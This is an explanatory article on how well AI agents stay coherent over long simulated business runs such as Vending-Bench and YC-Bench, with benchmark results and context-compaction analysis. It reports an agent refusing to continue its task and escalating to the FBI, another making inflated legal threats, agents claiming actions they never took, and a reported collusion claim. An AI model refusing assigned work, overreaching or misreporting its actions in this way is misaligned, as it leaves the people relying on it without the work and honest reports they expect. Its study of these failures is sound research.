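# How well AI systems stay coherent over long simulated episodes

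## What long-horizon coherence is and how it is measured

Long-horizon coherence is the ability of an AI system to keep an accurate picture of its situation and keep acting towards the same goal over a long episode, meaning one continuous run of a simulation. Most of the research concerns large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, working as agents. Software carries out an action the model chooses, such as sending an email or changing a price, then returns the result and prompts the model for the next action. Researchers set these agents to run imaginary companies for a simulated year, play video games to the end or carry out thousands of simple instructions in a row. They also study how long models that generate imaginary worlds, in text or video, can keep those worlds consistent.

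A system that answers single questions well can still be poor at staying coherent over a long episode. For example, an agent running a small shop may give a sensible price every time it is asked what to charge for a cold drink on a hot Saturday. On Monday it orders a hundred cans, which take four days to arrive. On Wednesday the shelf is still empty, and the agent, which can no longer see Monday's order, orders a hundred more. On Thursday it does the same again. Each order looks reasonable when the shelf is empty, but the agent has now spent the shop's money on drinks that nobody will buy.

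*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is meant to isolate this ability by giving language models a simulated vending machine to run. Each task is easy, so a bad result after months of simulated trading suggests a problem other than a lack of intelligence. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has agents run a start-up for a simulated year and lists what coherence requires: the agent must stay aligned with its goal, retain crucial facts from its past, and avoid repeating itself or making things up. One of the models tested, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the intelligence but lacked the coherence. On turn 7 of one run, it wrote down a correct formula for whether its staff could finish a contract in time, along with a rule to take one contract at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. Over three runs, it went bankrupt twice and ended with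 an average of $103,000, about half its starting money, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million.

### Acting in a world and being the world

The state of a simulation is the set of facts that hold in it at a given moment, such as stock, cash, a player's position, or the layout of a room. What a model must do to stay coherent depends on whether it has to keep track of the state itself.

In a simulated shop, an ordinary program keeps track of the state, so an agent that is wrong about how much cash it has can correct itself by asking for the balance. Staying coherent is harder for a world model, a model that predicts how an environment changes in response to actions and so can serve as the simulator. Suppose a player types "open the drawer" and the model writes that there is a key inside. Unless another program stores that fact, it exists only in the text so far, and if the model describes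 an empty drawer four hundred moves later, there is no separate record to check. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) makes the same point about language models that simulate software environments, which have to take in the whole interaction so far to predict each new response. This gets harder as the interaction grows. For models in this role, *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines coherence as whether chained predictions remain usable as the number of steps rises.

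A simulated world can also be consistent but wrong. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model, given only a prompt, simulated ALFWorld, a text environment of household chores. An agent completed 97% of its tasks in the simulation, but when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real ALFWorld, the success rate was 3%. A model used this way can invent a change that the real environment would not allow and then stay consistent with it, so the agent reaches its goal only in the simulation. When a model imitates an existing environment, researchers therefore have to check that it matches the original as well as that it is consistent.

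### What an agent still knows after its window has filled

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only parts of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness sends it the task and the history so far, carries out the action it requests, adds the result to the history and sends everything again. A test therefore measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

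The history grows with every step, but the context window has a fixed size. According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), if the harness doesn't manage the history, the session either stops when the window fills or starts silently losing its oldest content. Simulation designers often cut the history deliberately and provide external notes instead. The YC-Bench harness shows the model its last 20 turns and a writable scratchpad that appears in every prompt. In most Vending-Bench runs, the agent saw the last 30,000 tokens and had to look up anything older in its notes.

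Many working agents rely instead on compaction, in which the harness has the model summarise the history, discards the original and continues from the summary. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine in long runs and explains that systems trigger it well before the context window is full, because models recall details less reliably from a crowded window.

*Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, describes an agent whose context is summarised when it grows too long. The agent has to read and compare eight long reviews about animals used in research on ageing, taking four at a time. It starts with about 1,100 tokens in its context. Reading the first four reviews brings the total to 166,000, and writing a note on them brings it to 169,000. Opening the other four takes it past 180,000, the threshold Isabella He had set for triggering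 a summary. The model then replaces the earlier context with a summary of about 2,800 tokens, and on its next turn the agent has about 5,600 tokens in context. The summary outlines the task and its current stage, including that the agent has read the second batch but not yet written its note. Of the six facts Isabella He looked for, the summary included the three central ones, such as the 18-day lifespan of a laboratory worm, but left out three figures from the reviews' appendix tables.

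After compaction, an agent can draw on the standing instructions that the harness repeats each time, the summary, whatever has happened since, and anything outside the window that it can look up and has some reason to look up. The agent in this example could reopen the reviews, and a shopkeeping agent can always check its stock in the simulator, but its reason for avoiding a certain supplier may exist only in the discarded text.

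*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss by having agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the opening message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summary prompt explicitly called for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Yet task scores barely changed with the frequency of compaction for the two models with windows of about a million tokens that compacted often enough to judge. Because the summaries still included the goal and the work was saved in files, these agents could continue competently while losing track of the rules.

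*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) observes that each compaction works on the output of the previous one, so it can discard more information but cannot recover what was already lost. The model also has to choose what to keep before it is clear what it will need later, and it cannot detect a mistake in a summary from the summary alone.

Letting a model see more past turns does not always help either. When He and colleagues let four models see 20, 30, 40 or 50 past turns of the start-up simulation, three did best with 30 and one with 20.

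### Forgetting, drift and derailment

To find out how a run went wrong, researchers compare its transcript with its outcome. Anthropic's guide to evaluation defines the transcript as the full record of the run, including every message, action and result, and the outcome as the true state of the environment at the end. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked" in the transcript when the airline's database holds no reservation. Britain's AI Security Institute analyses transcripts as well as success rates because transcripts reveal types of failure and bugs in the test that success rates don't show.

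Forgetting is visible when an agent's action ignores a fact from earlier in the transcript, such as when it reorders goods that are already on their way. In YC-Bench, about a third of the clients secretly increase the work after the agent accepts a contract. An agent that doesn't note their names will accept their contracts again once the earlier failures fall outside the 20 turns it can see. Outdated notes can cause similar errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped updating its scratchpad early in a run, and the scratchpad still listed a balance of $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt.

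Drift is the gradual build-up of errors when a model's own outputs become its next inputs. Examples include the anti-cheating rules that fade from one summary to the next and a generated room whose walls shift a little every few seconds. Because no single entry in the record reveals drift, researchers have to compare the model's version with the true state, or with its own earlier version, at many points and see whether the gap widens. But according to *Agentic World Modeling*, most benchmarks test a system at one fixed length and don't show how its performance falls as the length grows.

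A derailment is easier to spot because the kind of action in the transcript changes. The agent misreads the state, acts on the misreading and does not return to its task. Backlund and Petersson's agents often took an expected delivery date as proof of delivery, tried to stock goods that had not arrived, and then tried to solve a problem that waiting would have solved. After that, the transcript contains mostly messages about the imaginary problem, or very little, and sales stop. The level of activity alone is a useful sign. On *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor test from Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year.

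Some failures fit none of these categories. Sonnet took four contracts even though its scratchpad, which it could see at the time, contained its rule to take one at a time. xAI's Grok 4.20 correctly noted that its money would last only another month, then accepted work from a client whose contracts had never succeeded. He et al. conclude that coherence is a chain of abilities, to perceive, record, retrieve and act consistently, and that different models fail at different points in the chain.

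### How long is a long episode?

Reports measure the length of an episode in units that can't be converted into one another. Business simulations usually count simulated days, with 365 in Vending-Bench 2 and 500 in *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), which simulates a software company. Reports can also count messages or actions, which comes closer to counting the chances to go wrong, since a small risk of error at each step compounds over a long run. Andon Labs puts a full year of Vending-Bench 2 at 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens. Studies of generated video count seconds of footage. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time.

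A simulated year involves far less than a year of work. One person who played Backlund and Petersson's original simulation got through 67 simulated days in five hours. At that pace a whole year would take about 27 hours, less than a working week. This estimate is rough because it comes from a single player on an early version, but no plausible correction would raise it to a year. The designers decide how much happens in a simulated day. In CEO-Bench the agent acts week by week, so it makes about 71 rounds of decisions in 500 days. In YC-Bench the clock jumps to the next scheduled event, and a full year took Claude Opus 4.6 about 70 minutes and Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash about six.

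Turn counts and token totals can also mislead. In YC-Bench, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Mini ran for thousands of turns but issued fewer than one command per ten turns. Token totals are inflated because a model re-reads its history at each step. The original vending machine runs used about 25 million tokens over 2,000 messages, or 12,500 per message. An e-mail to a wholesaler needs far fewer, so most of that total was very probably repeated text. The useful quantities for judging coherence are how many decisions depend on earlier ones and how much text separates a fact from the moment the agent needs it, but the usual headline figures include neither.

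### Why researchers use simulations

Researchers can repeat a simulation under the same conditions, which they couldn't do with a year-long test in a real company. The real test would also take a full year to run. Chen and colleagues gave each part of their simulated market its own random number generator. When two runs use the same starting number, an agent's market research uncovers the same customer groups in the same order, whatever the agent does elsewhere. Repetition matters because agents vary from run to run. Anthropic calculates that a model that succeeds in 75% of trials will succeed in three in a row only 42% of the time.

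A simulation also lets researchers check an agent's inferences against the true values. In CEO-Bench, the agent never sees how satisfied its customers are or what they would be willing to pay, and has to infer both from sales, cancellations and complaints. Researchers can look up both values, so they can tell with more certainty than in a real business whether the agent has misjudged its market.

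A long episode is cheap by comparison. A simulated year with Claude Opus 4.6 took 70 minutes to run and cost about $86 on average. Gemini 3 Flash, which also avoided bankruptcy in all its runs, cost less than $2. The stronger models are still expensive enough to keep samples small, with three runs per model in YC-Bench and CEO-Bench and five in Vending-Bench. Small differences between closely ranked models therefore deserve little weight.

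Simulations introduce their own errors. In Vending-Bench, a language model writes the suppliers' replies, and Chen and colleagues object that such a supplier can reward promises that no real wholesaler would accept. They therefore use fixed rules to decide almost everything in their own market. Final scores also mix coherence with other skills. In *MerchantBench*, a simulated online store, the best combination of model and harness ended the year with 27.3% of the average assets of human players, a gap that could come from lost orders, bad buying or both. Andon Labs finds that its most successful models work steadily and are good at getting low prices, but only the steady work counts as coherence.

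## The original vending machine simulation of 2025

When Backlund and Petersson began planning Vending-Bench in 2024, most benchmarks asked a model a single question and graded the answer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated that AI agents lacked coherence over long tasks, and the two wanted to test this. They also wanted to measure how well a model could accumulate money, since many scenarios of dangerous AI depend on that ability. Running a vending machine was simple enough to serve both purposes. In *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Backlund said that any adult could do it, and that even a fixed program could manage by reordering whatever sold well. A coherent agent should beat that program by learning over months what customers buy and by negotiating better prices with suppliers it already knows.

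### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep the machine in its location. The machine has twelve slots, half for small items and half for large ones. The agent can send and read email, search the internet, and check its bank balance and storeroom inventory. It can't physically operate the machine, so it writes instructions to a sub-agent, a second AI agent with its own tools, which stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. The main agent can then ask the sub-agent what it did. In a real shop, a human helper would do the sub-agent's job.

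To get stock, the agent searches for popular products and for wholesalers near its address, then emails the wholesalers. If an email address belongs to a real company, the simulation gathers facts about the company from the web, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a realistic reply that arrives the next day. An order must list the products and quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they are in the storeroom. These suppliers have no instructions to cheat or mislead, unlike some in Andon Labs' later Vending-Bench 2.

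A formula determines how much customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, a base level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a drink sells ten cans a day at $2 and loses 2% of its sales for every 1% added to the price. At $2.20, which is 10% higher, it would sell eight. The simulation then adjusts this figure for the day of the week, the month and the weather. It also rewards a good variety of products, cuts sales by up to half if there are too many, and adds random noise. Sales can never exceed the stock in the machine.

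Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what sold and whether it has mail. It can see the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, and it can keep notes in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries, and a database that it can search by meaning. Whenever it replies without using a tool, the harness sends it a short reminder to continue its mission. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which combines its cash, any money still in the machine, and its unsold goods at the price it paid.

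### The first results

Backlund and Petersson tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with five runs planned for each, and also had one person play. The table shows each model's average and worst net worth, the average day its sales stopped, and the average day its history reached the 30,000-token limit.

| Model | Average | Worst run | Worst ÷ average | Sales stopped (day) | Memory full (day) |
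|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0.21 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0.41 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | – | still selling on day 67 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0.74 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 0.72 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 0.83 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 0.71 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 0.47 | 50 | 47 |
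| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 0.79 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 1.00 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its money on average, but its results were uneven. Three of its five runs made money. The other two ended at $500 or less, so the three profitable runs must have averaged at least $3,370. Both Sonnet and o3-mini had a run in which they sold nothing.

In its best run, Sonnet tracked each product's remaining stock and average daily sales, and identified that sales were higher at weekends. It kept the same routine throughout, checking its balance and writing a summary every day, but it never reread the summaries. It also kept making the mistake of ordering new goods when the machine ran low instead of using those in its storeroom, so much of its net worth was in unsold products. The run ended with $500 or less in cash, as did all but one of the other nine runs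 by Sonnet and o3-mini.

The human player had no prior knowledge of the task and worked for five hours through a chat window with the same tools as the models. They saved suppliers' addresses and account numbers in the scratchpad, haggled over prices and tried a wide range of products, but missed the weekend pattern that Sonnet had found. By day 67 they had $844. This run shows that a newcomer can learn the simulation from its instructions and keep a machine going for two months, but not how often people fail. The player thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played, but a single success would be likely even if three in ten players went bankrupt. Petersson has since described this as the "N = 1 problem" in his company's real businesses, where one incident proves that something can happen but not how often.

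The human score is also hard to compare with the models' scores because the human run was shorter. o3-mini's runs lasted roughly 107 simulated days on average, judging from its figures for when sales stopped. Its average profit of $407 therefore comes to less than $4 a day, while the human made more than $5. Sonnet made about $14 a day, which supports the claim that the best model could out-earn this player, but o3-mini may rank above the human only because its runs were longer.

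With only five runs, a model that derails a fifth of the time has about a one-in-three chance of never derailing. o3-mini made a profit in four runs and Sonnet in three, but this difference is very weak evidence that o3-mini is more reliable. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average equals its worst result in both net worth and units sold, so its row probably comes from a single run.

### From an early restocking attempt to the FBI

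Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and went wrong because of a common mistake about an expected delivery date. The agent starts work in the morning, but deliveries can arrive later in the day. Sonnet told the sub-agent to stock the machine before the delivery arrived, and the sub-agent reported errors because there was nothing to stock.

The agent had also misunderstood when a run ends early. The limit is ten days of unpaid fees, but the agent thought it was ten days without a sale, so it treated its empty machine as an emergency. At message 190 it searched the web for emergency contacts and ways to reach senior management. Three messages later it emailed an "Executive Team" about the imminent failure of the business, though no one in the simulation could answer. At message 245 it sent a final notice that the business was closing.

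The simulation has no procedure for closing the business. According to Petersson's account in The Cognitive Revolution, the agent was trying to give up and save its remaining money, but the simulation kept charging it $2 a day. The charge was evidence that the business was still open. The agent still believed the business had closed, so it complained of unauthorised fees at message 311 and reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center at message 359.

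After that, it refused every reminder to continue. It replied that the business was dead and that only law enforcement could deal with the matter. At message 411 it answered in the form of a crime database entry, listing $24 as stolen and $476 as under attack. It then wrote that the business was physically impossible, and later that it would be silent. The harness sent reminders for another 600 messages, and the run ended at message 1,076 with an empty reply.

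The $24 equals twelve days of fees, and the remaining $476 matches Sonnet's worst score, so this was very probably its worst run. An agent that had done nothing for twelve days would also have had $476 left. The simulated clock moves only when the agent acts, so its refusal to act also stopped the fees. The score alone therefore gives little idea of how badly the run went.

Petersson accepts that the test's repeated reminder might have contributed to the failures. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, thought he could get better results from current models with a system designed for the job. Petersson replied that a model derailed by something so small is a long way from superintelligence, and that this is useful to know. His reply is convincing about how the derailment began, since the human player kept the business going in the same simulation. It is less convincing about why the derailment never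 ended, because hundreds of identical reminders gave the agent no new information, whereas a colleague could have pointed out that the goods had arrived. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) notes that in the company's real shops, a reminder about profit and feasibility from staff or a well-meaning customer can get an agent back on track.

### Other failures and a recovery

o3-mini's worst run also began with goods that were still in transit. The agent tried to find someone who could resolve the supposed problem, and later stopped using its tools properly. Around message 758 it wrote that it would move on to the next day, but it only described the action and never issued the command. The harness reminded it to use its tools, and it wrote almost the same sentence again. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. Unlike Sonnet, o3-mini was still trying to carry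 on with the task, but it didn't notice that its words were having no effect.

Gemini 1.5 Pro likewise failed to recognize that its orders hadn't arrived. At message 1,729, it wrote that it had only a few dollars left and that the business was close to collapse. It still had about half its starting money, which one balance check would have shown.

The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom once, before its order had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day with threats of legal action, though the products arrived in the meantime. The deadlines shrank from thirty days to one second, and a dispute over $272.50 of products grew into a demand for $30,926.50.

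In all these cases, the agent acted on a false belief about a delivery and then failed to check it. The models' tone afterwards varied widely, but that matters less for coherence than the failure to check. Sonnet's second-shortest run failed less dramatically. Sonnet had not understood how to stock the machine and left it empty, but it blamed the lack of sales on a poor location and began looking into permits for a new site. Each email or search was reasonable for someone moving a business.

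In one example of recovery, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that the business had failed, and by message 970 it was writing pleas for something to do. It then began to write a story with itself as a character, in which it checked its inbox. At message 1,081 it worked out from the date on a delivery email that the goods had arrived after its attempt to stock the machine. It told the sub-agent to restock, and sales resumed. The information it needed had been in its inbox, but it took more than 800 messages to compare the delivery date with the date of its stocking attempt. Backlund and Petersson mention other recoveries but describe them as rare.

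Some agents gradually became less active without failing suddenly. Daily tool use declined over time in all the leading models and dropped markedly after about day 120. o3-mini went through long stretches of skipping to the next morning without restocking or writing to suppliers. Backlund and Petersson tested whether financial pressure was the cause by varying GPT-4o mini's daily fee. Removing the fee did not keep the model working; it sold no more than before and tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. Raising the fee to $5 ended every run before day 100.

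### Did the agents run out of memory?

Many agents traded for weeks before they stopped, so their limited memory is a plausible cause. Models often do worse with longer inputs, and if that was the problem, performance should fall while the visible history grows towards its 30,000-token limit. Alternatively, the agents may have forgotten facts as old messages dropped out of view, which can only begin once the history reaches that limit.

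Backlund and Petersson mainly consider whether long input caused the breakdowns, and they have a good case that it didn't. The models they tested can accept between 100,000 and 2 million tokens, so a 30,000-token history is well within their range. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history had stopped growing. They conclude that memory limits don't cause the breakdowns either, but this goes further than their evidence. In seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the memory was full, as one would expect if forgetting were the cause. Sonnet's long delay doesn't rule out forgetting, because an agent may not need a lost fact until weeks later.

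The paper also reports a correlation of only 0.167 between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. The figure is low because of Gemini 2.0 Pro, the model that seems to have been run only once, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81.

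The higher figure doesn't show that full memory ended sales. An agent that writes a lot each day both fills its memory and uses up its 2,000 messages earlier in the simulation, so the two dates could move together without one causing the other. Nine averages can't separate these possibilities. A better test would compare the two dates within each of the forty or so runs and look at what information had just left the agent's view.

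Backlund and Petersson tested the effect of memory more directly by giving GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history. The agents with more memory did worse. The agents used the note-taking tools about equally in all three settings, so better notes don't explain why those with less memory did well. The result counts against forgetting as the main problem, and it fits He and colleagues' later finding that showing agents more past turns often didn't help. However, it comes from one fairly weak model with five runs per setting. In the standard setting, only two of GPT-4o mini's five runs made money. If each run has a 40% chance of success, five runs will include no more than one success about a third of the time, so luck alone could produce a sizeable difference between settings.

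The transcripts give better evidence about the derailments. The one that led Sonnet to contact the FBI began before message 190 of an 18-day run. Sonnet's memory took 51 days to fill on average, so the messages about its order were probably still in memory when it mistook an expected delivery for a completed one. If so, more memory would not have helped. On average, Haiku's sales also stopped well before its memory was full. Forgetting could still explain some of the slower declines. In its real shops, Andon Labs has seen agents make false statements because the correct information no longer fits in the context window.

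### Later models and the worst run

If Sonnet had doubled its profits in its three good runs, its average would have risen sharply, even with just as many derailments. The worst run improves only if the agent stays on task every time, so it is a better measure of coherence than the average, but it still doesn't show what went wrong. *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending benchmark, argues that final results do little to explain why agents succeed or fail, and the FBI run's $476 is a good example.

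xAI presented a Vending-Bench result when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025. R&D World reported that the model had doubled the net worth of its rivals. Elon Musk joked that a million vending machines would make $4.7 billion a year, which works out at about $4,700 per machine, more than twice Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average. But a gain of that size could come from better buying and pricing as well as from fewer derailments.

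A model's worst result divided by its average is a rough measure of consistency. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratio was about 0.21. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a ratio of about 0.86 in November 2025, according to a reposted copy of the Vending-Bench leaderboard. At that ratio, the worst run makes a profit if the average is above about $580. The higher ratio suggests a large improvement in consistency, though the evidence is second-hand and the worst of a handful of runs is a noisy measure.

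The ratio is misleading for models that barely trade. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.83 in the original tests, almost as high as Gemini 3 Pro's score, although four of its five runs failed within days without a sale. An agent that sells nothing still has most of its $500 after a few weeks, so a model that fails nearly every time can look consistent. Only a high ratio and a high average together show that a model can keep a business going reliably. Similarly, Backlund and Petersson said in their original paper that they would consider the test saturated once models consistently reached a high net worth with little variation between runs.

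## The second vending machine simulation across model generations

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025. The agent still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location, now in San Francisco, but a run lasts a full simulated year. Andon Labs says a run usually takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, while runs in the original Vending-Bench stopped at 2,000.

The second simulation scores an agent by its bank balance on the last day, while the original also counted unsold goods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run in the original ended with $500 or less in cash, so it would have made no profit under the new rule. An agent must now sell its stock and collect the cash from the machine before the year ends. The instructions explain how Andon Labs will judge the result, so an agent that finishes with a full storeroom has lost track of its goal or planned badly.

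Andon Labs also made the simulation harder, drawing on its experience with real vending machines. Some suppliers now quote absurd prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and even the honest ones try to get as much as they can from the agent. Deliveries can be late, a supplier the agent has relied on for months can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent now has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

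These changes give the agent more to remember. If it discovers in March that a wholesaler cheats, it needs to remember this in September, when the same wholesaler may turn up in a search. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, gives a context limit of 69,000 tokens, beyond which the harness trims the history. That is more than twice the original's 30,000 but still far too little for a year of emails. The agent also can't reverse payments, including those to fraudulent suppliers.

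OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one of the first models tested, trusted its suppliers too much. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on a run in which the model paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. The model also bought soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6, which leaves little room for profit in a vending machine.

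### Average balances from November 2025 to November 2026

The table shows average final balances for selected models running a vending machine alone, by the month the model or its result appeared. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes GPT, Google makes Gemini and xAI makes Grok.

| Month | Model | Average balance |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $574 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | $1,473 |
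| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $7,524 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $5,680 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
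| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |

The best score tripled in a year. Andon Labs fits a straight line to the scores of the models that set records, and the line rises by $822 a month. The fit is close, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would mean that every point lay on the line. But the line leaves out every model that did worse than an earlier one, so it tracks the best model available at each date and is little help in predicting how the next release will score.

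Of the six later Claude models in the table, five made less than Opus 4.7. The sixth, Opus 5, made $245 more, a difference far too small to separate them given the leaderboard's margins of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,181 for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's best balance, by contrast, doubled between April and September. The Grok models improved even faster. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Grok 4.3 ended the year with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537.

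The lead at the top is also uncertain. The balance that 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported for Gemini 4 Carbon is $970 above GPT-6 Astra's, which is less than Astra's margin of ±$1,074. The leaderboard averages five runs per model, while the September post used six. Some models differ more clearly in cost than in balance. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which earns 93% as much.

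### The Arena and the disputed $11,182

Vending-Bench Arena uses the same simulation but puts several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can email each other, trade and send money, and each is scored on its own balance. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that summarised a report by RuntimeWire, the agents know their rivals are AI systems but see them only under human pseudonyms. They can report unfair behaviour to the management, which only sends an automatic reply.

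Opus 5 earned its $11,182 in a solo run, not in the Arena, though press reports differ on this. Andon Labs' leaderboard for solo runs lists $11,181.87 for Opus 5, and its September post repeats the figure beside other solo results. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) mistakenly described the amount as the result of a year of competition. Opus 5 came second in the Arena round of 24 July, although RuntimeWire's headline had it colluding to win the simulation. It finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

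GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 in the Arena, although it had made about $1,560 less when each ran a machine alone. In April, GPT-5.5 likewise beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which cited a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Opus 4.7 had made about $3,400 more than GPT-5.5 alone. An agent with no competitors can charge high prices and lose only some of its sales, whereas Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Opus 4.8 adapted poorly. It priced Coke well above its rivals and kept the price there after sales had stopped, calling this premium positioning in its reasoning.

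In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of four Arena games and averaged $10,530, followed by Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. All three had made more when playing alone. Arena balances depend on which other models are competing, so the rise in the winning balance from about $7,400 in July to $10,530 in September isn't evidence of progress in the way a rise in solo balances would be.

### Why Opus 4.8 made less than Opus 4.7

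Opus 4.8 made about $5,150 less than the model it replaced, a 47% drop. Andon Labs compared Opus 4.8's failures to those of much weaker models in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and in one run it spent more than $9,000 on a "membership". If that run was one of five in the average, the membership lowered the average by about $1,800, roughly a third of the fall. Opus 4.8 also accepted prices from legitimate suppliers that were about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

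Other failures look more like a loss of coherence. The agent often left its machine mostly empty, although it could check the stock at any time. It rewrote the same strategy note about 100 times per run, or once every three or four simulated days, which might be reasonable for a plan that needs regular updates. But it also accumulated about a dozen overlapping notes, including "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". An agent that remembered its first note would have little reason to create the second, and with two versions it may later read the outdated one.

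Andon Labs suspected that Opus 4.8 was thinking too much. Developers can set a model's reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning text it writes before acting. At the "Max" setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. This text takes up room in the context window, so the harness has to compact the history sooner. Opus 4.8 went through more than twice as many compactions, and in each one it could lose a supplier's record or the name of an existing note.

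Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs reduced the effort to "High", as the hypothesis predicts. It then used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 at Max but still made less money, so heavy reasoning can explain only part of the difference. A post on X collected by Backlist points to another partial explanation in Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.8, which reports weak robustness against adversarial agents. This is consistent with the model's payments to fraudulent wholesalers.

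The comparison between High and Max doesn't isolate the effect of compaction either, because lowering the effort changes the agent's decisions as well as its memory. More deliberation might lead a model to justify buying a membership. The instructions also mention a charge of $100 per million output tokens, according to the summary that gives the context limit. If the simulator deducts this charge for reasoning, longer reasoning lowers the balance even when the agent forgets nothing. The charge would explain the whole fall only if the agent produced about 51 million extra tokens, so it is more likely a contributing cause than the main one. A better test would keep Opus 4.8 at Max and enlarge its context window, or keep it at High and force it to compact more often.

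Compaction could still hurt performance more in the vending simulation than in programming. Salle and colleagues found that frequent compaction barely affected the scores of their coding agents, whose work was saved in files. A vending agent has no list of which suppliers lied unless it keeps one itself.

Claude Fable 5 shows no comparable benefit from lower effort. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model's runs fell in roughly the same range at every setting, well below Opus 4.7. It also lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. Its effort setting may make less difference to how quickly its context fills up, so that it compacts about as often at every level. Or it may compact less at lower effort but still earn little because it buys badly. Counting compactions at each setting would help to decide between these explanations. The second seems somewhat more likely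 because a later version, Fable 5.2, bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods, although it also had trouble with its memory.

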